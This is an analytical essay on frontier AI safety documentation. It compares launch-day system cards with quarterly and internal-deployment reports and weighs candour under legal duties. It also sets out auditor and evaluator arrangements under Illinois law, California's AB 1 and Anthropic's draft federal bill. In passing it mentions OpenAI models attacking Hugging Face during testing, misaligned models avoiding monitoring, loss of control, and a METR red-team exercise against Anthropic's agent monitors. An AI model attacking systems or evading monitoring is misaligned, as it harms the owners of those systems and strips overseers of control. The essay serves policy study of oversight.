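The FAA's reliance on Boeing is the clearest example of a regulator depending on the firm it oversees. The FAA authorised some Boeing employees to check the company's designs on the agency's behalf. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, one of them raised concerns within Boeing in 2016 about faulty sensor data and repeated activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, but did not pass them on to the FAA. Both problems were central factors in the two 737 MAX crashes. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that the arrangement did not give these employees enough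 independence.

But independence alone was not enough, since Volkswagen deceived officials for years even though they did not depend on the company. Under the later settlements, the Justice Department chose Volkswagen's monitor from candidates the company proposed, whereas Boeing may choose its own compliance consultant, according to Fortune (2025).

The power to block a product was far more useful to officials after somebody had found a discrepancy. It did not help them discover Volkswagen's fraud, because they had already approved the cars. Volkswagen had withstood months of questions, but it faced losing a whole model year of sales if it did not satisfy the officials. The threat of suspension similarly stopped TikTok's rewards within two days.

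### Companies that nobody caught

These four cases are a biased sample, because companies that evade a rule successfully do not appear in plea agreements. Suppose 100 companies break a documentation rule, 60 by filing late and 40 by falsifying results. If officials catch 90% of the late filers and 10% of the falsifiers, they will know of 54 late documents and four false ones. Falsification would then make up about 7% of the violations they know of, although it made up 40% of all violations.

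The sample also includes no companies that complied. Other carmakers applied for the same emissions certificates under the same rules, and some may have had as much to gain from cheating. Without knowing how they behaved, nobody can estimate how much each condition raises the risk. The cases show that evasion is possible under these conditions, but they are better evidence of how officials uncover it than of how often it happens.

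Even the official accounts need to be read with some caution, because Volkswagen, Boeing and Cruise admitted facts as part of deals with prosecutors. Those deals gave them a reason to accept an account that a jury might have rejected, as the acquittal of Boeing's pilot suggests. The record is also biased towards evasions that were easier to discover, which is harder to correct for. No authority has yet found that a frontier developer falsified a system card, but officials are least likely to have noticed this kind of evasion if the false card was well made.

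## The argument over timing, candour and outside checking

If a company can't release a model until it has finished the safety document, its staff have a strong reason to finish it quickly. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks this rush does enough damage that laws should set a different deadline. He isn't arguing for less transparency, and most of his critics also want better documents. He and his critics disagree about when companies should write them, whether legal duties make companies less frank, and who should check the result.

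### Why launch day may be the wrong deadline

AI companies already rush to release models, and each release needs work from many teams. Greenblatt expects that if a document can delay a launch, managers will press staff to finish it on time, almost regardless of quality. Safety researchers would also lose time they could have spent on better tests.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and has since resigned, describes something similar (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He complained that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, while OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices. But Robinson blamed the company's culture, and a company with that culture could rush a quarterly report too. He wants AI labs to run like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer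 quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). Nuclear plants need a regulator's licence before they start up, so people can evidently work carefully under a hard deadline if everyone expects the review to take a long time.

Greenblatt also thinks most of the danger probably comes from models that companies use internally. By launch day, someone may already have stolen the model, or it may have caused harm during testing, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face. A launch-day rule may encourage people to think a model is harmless until customers can use it. The rule also requires no document for a model that the company never releases. This would matter most if companies' internal models became much more capable than their public ones, for example because AI had started to speed up AI research.

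He would prefer a report every quarter or, failing that, a grace period of perhaps a month after each release. The quarterly report would also cover an unreleased model if staff had used it for longer than a set period and it was clearly more capable than the company's public models. Companies could wait a few months before disclosing such a model, to protect their plans.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, starts using a new model internally on 10 January and releases it on 10 June. Under a launch-day rule, the public first reads about the model's risks five months later. A quarterly report due on 31 March could describe them after 11 weeks. If Larkfield never releases the model, the launch-day rule doesn't require it to publish anything about those risks.

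For those 11 weeks, outsiders would have to rely on what Larkfield had reported about its previous model. Greenblatt accepts this as long as progress is fairly gradual and companies keep their safeguards strong enough for any model they might plausibly train in the next six months or so. If progress became much faster, he would want more frequent reports. Progress may already be fast enough to cause problems. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and the more dangerous GPT-6 Astra in September, so a report on the first could have been badly out of date within weeks.

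### The case for a deadline before launch

The best reply to Greenblatt comes from clinical trials. Sponsors mostly registered their trials on time, when journals still required it, but posted most results late or not at all. Greenblatt's grace period would put AI developers in the same position as sponsors with results to post, since a company that has launched its model already has the revenue and is busy with the next one.

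Unlike many trial sponsors, AI developers will soon want to release something else. A law could therefore bar a company from releasing a new model while an earlier report is overdue. The company would still have a strong reason to finish the report, but staff wouldn't have to write it in launch week. They would still rush somewhat when a launch fell near the end of a quarter, though the company would know well in advance when the quarter ended.

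A law could also set separate deadlines for different parts of the document. Records that testing produces anyway, such as the list of tests, the raw results and the scoring rules, could be due before release. The full analysis, which suffers more from being rushed, could have another month. The EU's Code of Practice does roughly the reverse, since a company using its extension sends its reasons first and its test results later. If officials could have only one of these on launch day, I think the results would be more useful, because a company can write plausible reasons quickly.

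The two sides are also partly thinking of different readers. A hospital about to build a service on a model needs to know the model's faults before it starts, and a quarterly report may come too late. People worried about sabotage or theft inside an AI company gain little from a launch-day card. Neither schedule serves both groups, which is a fairly strong argument for having both launch-day cards and regular reports.

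### Reports on models inside the company

California's SB 53 already requires quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from developers' internal use of their models, but it does not specify what facts about that use the summaries should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list that covers the models' capabilities, what staff use them for, the safeguards, and the company's rules for internal use.

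They count a model as internally deployed if it does privileged tasks, such as writing training code, generating training data or evaluating other models, even if customers can use it too. The more common definition includes only models that nobody outside the company can use, so it would miss a public chatbot model that also runs for days inside the company with access to its training systems.

If a company will answer only a few questions, Charnock and colleagues would ask these four:

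- Which worrying behaviours does it watch for, and how will it respond to them?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to internal use?
- What share of changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

Answers to the last question would be especially informative when compared over time. If Larkfield reported 95% in one quarter and 40% in the next, officials would learn, without reading any of Larkfield's code, that people were withdrawing from the process.

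Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days or after any significant change in internal use, whichever comes first. They prefer a separate report to a section in the system card, because a card would miss internal work unrelated to the model on sale. But they concede that significant changes may be frequent and could tempt companies to rush the reports, a worry Greenblatt also raises. One solution they discuss is to make a report's length depend on how much has changed, so that a company whose risks had hardly changed could mostly reaffirm its last report.

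Some of this information is sensitive. A company that revealed how much computing power it had moved to internal research might push its rivals to do the same, and details of its monitoring could help an attacker or a misaligned model avoid that monitoring. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing summaries and sending the details to regulators or trusted outsiders.

Charnock and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because the reports create a written record. Volkswagen also created a written record, yet it cheated on emissions tests even though outsiders could buy its cars and test them. Charnock and colleagues accept that a report on internal models is hard to verify without access. They point to a recent assessment in which four developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) let METR examine the strongest models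 they were using internally. This shows that companies can arrange such access, though these four did so voluntarily.

California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1, would go further than quarterly reporting. It would make developers assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and again before release, according to her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Greenblatt dislikes deadlines at the start of internal use because they could make the rush worse and companies would resist revealing unreleased models. AB 1 partly avoids these objections if developers can keep the assessment confidential at that stage.

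It would still be hard to say when internal use begins, because developers keep training and adjusting a model while their staff use it. But companies can set a starting point when they want to. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test Claude Mythos Preview before wide internal use, though that is very little time to test whether a powerful model is safe.

### Whether legal duties make companies less frank

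When false statements can bring penalties, a company's lawyers have a reason to cut anything a prosecutor could quote. There is some evidence that this happens. Google's vague statement about its training data probably satisfied California's law but was of little use to anyone, and OpenAI may have left some of its practices out of the framework it wrote for regulators. Charnock and colleagues add that pressure to publish can discourage a company from examining its own governance closely.

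Companies were vague before anyone required them to publish, as Meta was about Llama 2's training data. Plaintiffs can quote a voluntary system card as easily as a compulsory one, and laws against misleading customers cover both. A duty to publish should therefore be judged by how much vagueness it adds and by what readers would have had without it.

Suppose four of ten developers publish frank documents by choice and the other six publish nothing. A new law makes the six publish vague documents, and two of the frank developers become vague too. All ten now comply, but readers have two useful documents instead of four, along with eight poor ones. If the law also led one of the six to test properly, the result would be harder to judge. No one has measured these effects for AI safety documents, and a survey that counts documents would show only the rise from four to ten.

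Supporters of legal duties reply, with good reason, that frank practices can disappear if companies are free to abandon them. Companies often loosened the commitments that Zhu traced, and AI21 Labs stopped publishing some of its figures after a year. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer in California can no longer choose not to publish transparency reports. But the law protects the existence of the documents much better than their quality, since a company can still weaken its own safety framework.

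Others defend voluntary standards because a company can replace an outdated test within weeks, while a legislature might take years. Voluntary standards can also affect negligence cases without a new law. Someone suing for negligence has to show that the company did not take reasonable care, and courts look at what careful companies in the same industry do. If most developers test for pathogen risk and Larkfield doesn't, a plaintiff can use that against it.

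Courts do not have to accept an industry's habits as good enough. In a 1932 American case, a court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their boats lacked working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried such radios at the time. A developer therefore can't be sure that following a weak common practice will protect it from liability.

This is an advantage of voluntary standards, but a limited one for catastrophic risk. A negligence case requires a victim who can show that the missing precaution caused the harm, so it begins only after the damage. Negligence liability also creates the same pressure to write vague policies, because a company that breaks a demanding policy gives the plaintiff a better case.

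Confidentiality would relieve some of that pressure. The EU already receives Model Reports almost without redactions, and Charnock and colleagues think developers will cooperate more with outside reviewers who agree to keep their findings private. A company may still worry about a regulator reading confidential findings, but they won't immediately drive away customers. The candour objection is therefore a decent reason not to require developers to publish every test result, but a much weaker reason to withhold the results from officials.

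### Who checks the documents, and who pays them

A confidential report is of little use unless someone competent reads it and can act on it. The table compares four ways to arrange that. Illinois has enacted one of them, compliance reviews, which start in 2028. The US already uses another, blocking reviews, for medical devices.

| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays the checker | Access | What happens on failure |
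|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance review (Illinois) | The developer chooses and pays, but the fee can't depend on the result | Unredacted documents, on the company's premises if it insists | The company publishes a summary and the state can seek penalties, but the model stays on sale |
| Embedded evaluators (AB 1) | The state assigns them; the sponsor's summary does not name the payer | They work inside the company; the summary does not list what they can see | The state can issue emergency orders |
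| Blocking review (as for medical devices) | An authority does the review, and the applicant pays it a fee | The full application, plus answers to follow-up questions | No release |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | The developer may pay, but the fee can't depend on the result | Periodic evaluation of the company and its frontier models | The evaluator reports an imminent risk, and a federal court decides whether to stop the model |

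Compliance reviews are the easiest of these to introduce because an auditor compares what a company promised with what it did, which requires less agreement on how safe a model should be. California nearly introduced them, but to address opposition to SB 53, lawmakers dropped the bill's requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis.

California has since begun to regulate auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the governor signed SB 813, on independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, on a register of AI auditors, in September. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the register must exist by January 2029, after which unregistered people may not carry out the audits it covers.

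A register can exclude unqualified auditors, but those on it still have an incentive to please their clients. Evaluators usually work on behalf of the companies whose systems they audit (Johnson, 2026, *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of standards for independent evaluation. Gujarat's pollution auditors became much more honest once factories no longer chose or paid them, but Illinois lets AI developers choose and pay their own auditors.

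AB 1 would shift the choice of evaluators to the state, which would assign them to work inside large frontier developers, defined in the bill as those spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. The arrangement would be close to Gujarat's if developers paid into a state fund and the state paid the evaluators, but a developer that paid its own evaluator directly might still find ways to reward leniency.

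Embedded evaluators could also ease the problem of timing, because they would be present during testing and would not have to wait for the finished document. An evaluator could ask Larkfield, months before the card came out, why it was counting refusals as wrong answers, and could observe models that it never released. Working alongside the developer's staff might, however, lead evaluators to adopt their colleagues' views. The FAA relied on Boeing employees to check Boeing's designs, with poor results, though AB 1's evaluators would not be the developer's own staff.

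The bill would also let California's Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident, and let officials stop a model's training in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026). Developers would have 24 hours to report such incidents, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The bill would expand the definition of a critical safety incident to include the kind of loss of control that SB 53 did not cover in the summer of 2026.

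In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly supports AB 1, provided lawmakers fix some technical problems, and notes that the state's Justice Department is co-sponsoring it. He also describes a more aggressive bill, SB 27, which would delay developers' use of new models for AI research. Lawmakers introduced both on 7 December 2026, and neither is law.

A blocking review gives the checker the most power, because the company has to persuade the checker before it can sell anything. It would also need a standard for refusal, and AI has few tests that everyone accepts. An authority that refused too easily could keep useful models off the market, including ones that find security flaws before criminals do, but requiring overwhelming evidence would make refusals rare. Reviewers can also grant approval based on false documentation, as they did for Volkswagen and Boeing.

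### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would have independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and check the companies' models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a specified kind would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours. Commerce could then ask a federal court to stop the model, but no other agency could suspend it.

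The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, and only if that risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades control. None of the incidents AI companies had disclosed that summer appears to have reached this level, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

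Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July that would also let the government stop risky models. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators under Anthropic's draft could certify themselves, while the FRONTIER Act has licensing requirements. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. This problem is serious, and something similar happened in Gujarat before the reform.

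Hashim's other main complaint is about the court, which would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Encode's Nathan Calvin noticed that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

Anthropic has a reason to want a judge involved. That summer, the federal government used export controls to shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models after a rapid series of phone calls with company executives. A requirement to present evidence in court would protect every developer from decisions made that way. But a judge can review officials' decisions without deciding each case afresh, and a court that must weigh only one kind of harm is likely to block too few models. The draft's requirement of imminent risk also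 suits AI poorly, because an evaluator might show that a model could help someone build a weapon without knowing of anyone who planned to.

Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security and with ways to handle failed containment and AI that automates AI research. A spokesperson for Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies", but the company later told lawmakers that the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that wording. The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting. If the draft replaced Illinois's audit with one by a self-certified evaluator, outside checking of frontier developers could become weaker than it is due to be in 2028.

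### Cost, secrecy and too few evaluators

All of these arrangements cost money, and the burden is heaviest for smaller developers. If an evaluator and the paperwork cost $5 million a year, that would be 5% of a $100 million research budget but only 0.1% of a $5 billion one. AB 1 reduces this problem by reserving its strictest duties for large developers. But it also lowers the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's figure, so some companies could face duties for the first time.

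Mowshowitz answers the charge that such bills favour the leading companies by pointing out that the bills' meaningful restrictions apply only to those companies. That is a good reply for a small firm that builds ordinary products. It is less reassuring for a newcomer hoping to catch up with the leaders, because the restrictions would apply to it in full just as it became a serious rival.

Charnock and colleagues expect the cost of reporting on internal models to fall mostly at the start, when a company has to list the models and decide who writes the reports. After that, the company could reuse tests and documents it already has. It would still pay an evaluator's salary every year, but that would probably be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

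The need for secrecy is a stronger objection to embedded evaluators than to annual auditors, because someone who works inside a company every day will learn about its unreleased models and research plans and could take that knowledge to a competitor. Rules on confidentiality and later employment would help. Companies have already accepted some of this risk. Charnock and colleagues report that a METR researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several weaknesses that Anthropic's own staff had missed.

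A shortage of evaluators may be the most immediate obstacle. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. Qualified people can often earn more at an AI company, and strict licensing would shrink the supply further. Loose licensing would let more people in but encourage the bargain audits that Bullock described. The shortage is a good reason to begin with the few largest developers, where a small number of evaluators would cover most of the risk. Requirements should not wait until there are more evaluators, because people are unlikely to train for the work unless the law requires it.

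The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected to California's auditor laws on different grounds, arguing that the state was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. A company that had to satisfy several incompatible audits would waste scarce evaluators' time as well as its own money. States could avoid much of this by accepting each other's audits, as long as developers did not all go to one lenient state for their audits.

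### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025. It wanted the law to require monitoring new models for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, during training and evaluation. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. These duties would begin well before a model's release, and Greenblatt and others think most of the danger lies in that earlier period.

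The request may also have suited OpenAI commercially. The company already paid for such monitoring, which it said had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a new law would make its competitors pay too. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Fortune that the costs could become a "moat" around established developers. OpenAI had itself warned the governor a year earlier that large firms can absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often can't.

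Kimura thought that the rules could protect OpenAI from competition and still be necessary, which seems right. A company's motives are a reason to look closely at where the thresholds are set, but they don't make monitoring during training less useful. Who would see the results matters more, because if developers did the monitoring themselves, the state would still depend on their account of what they found.
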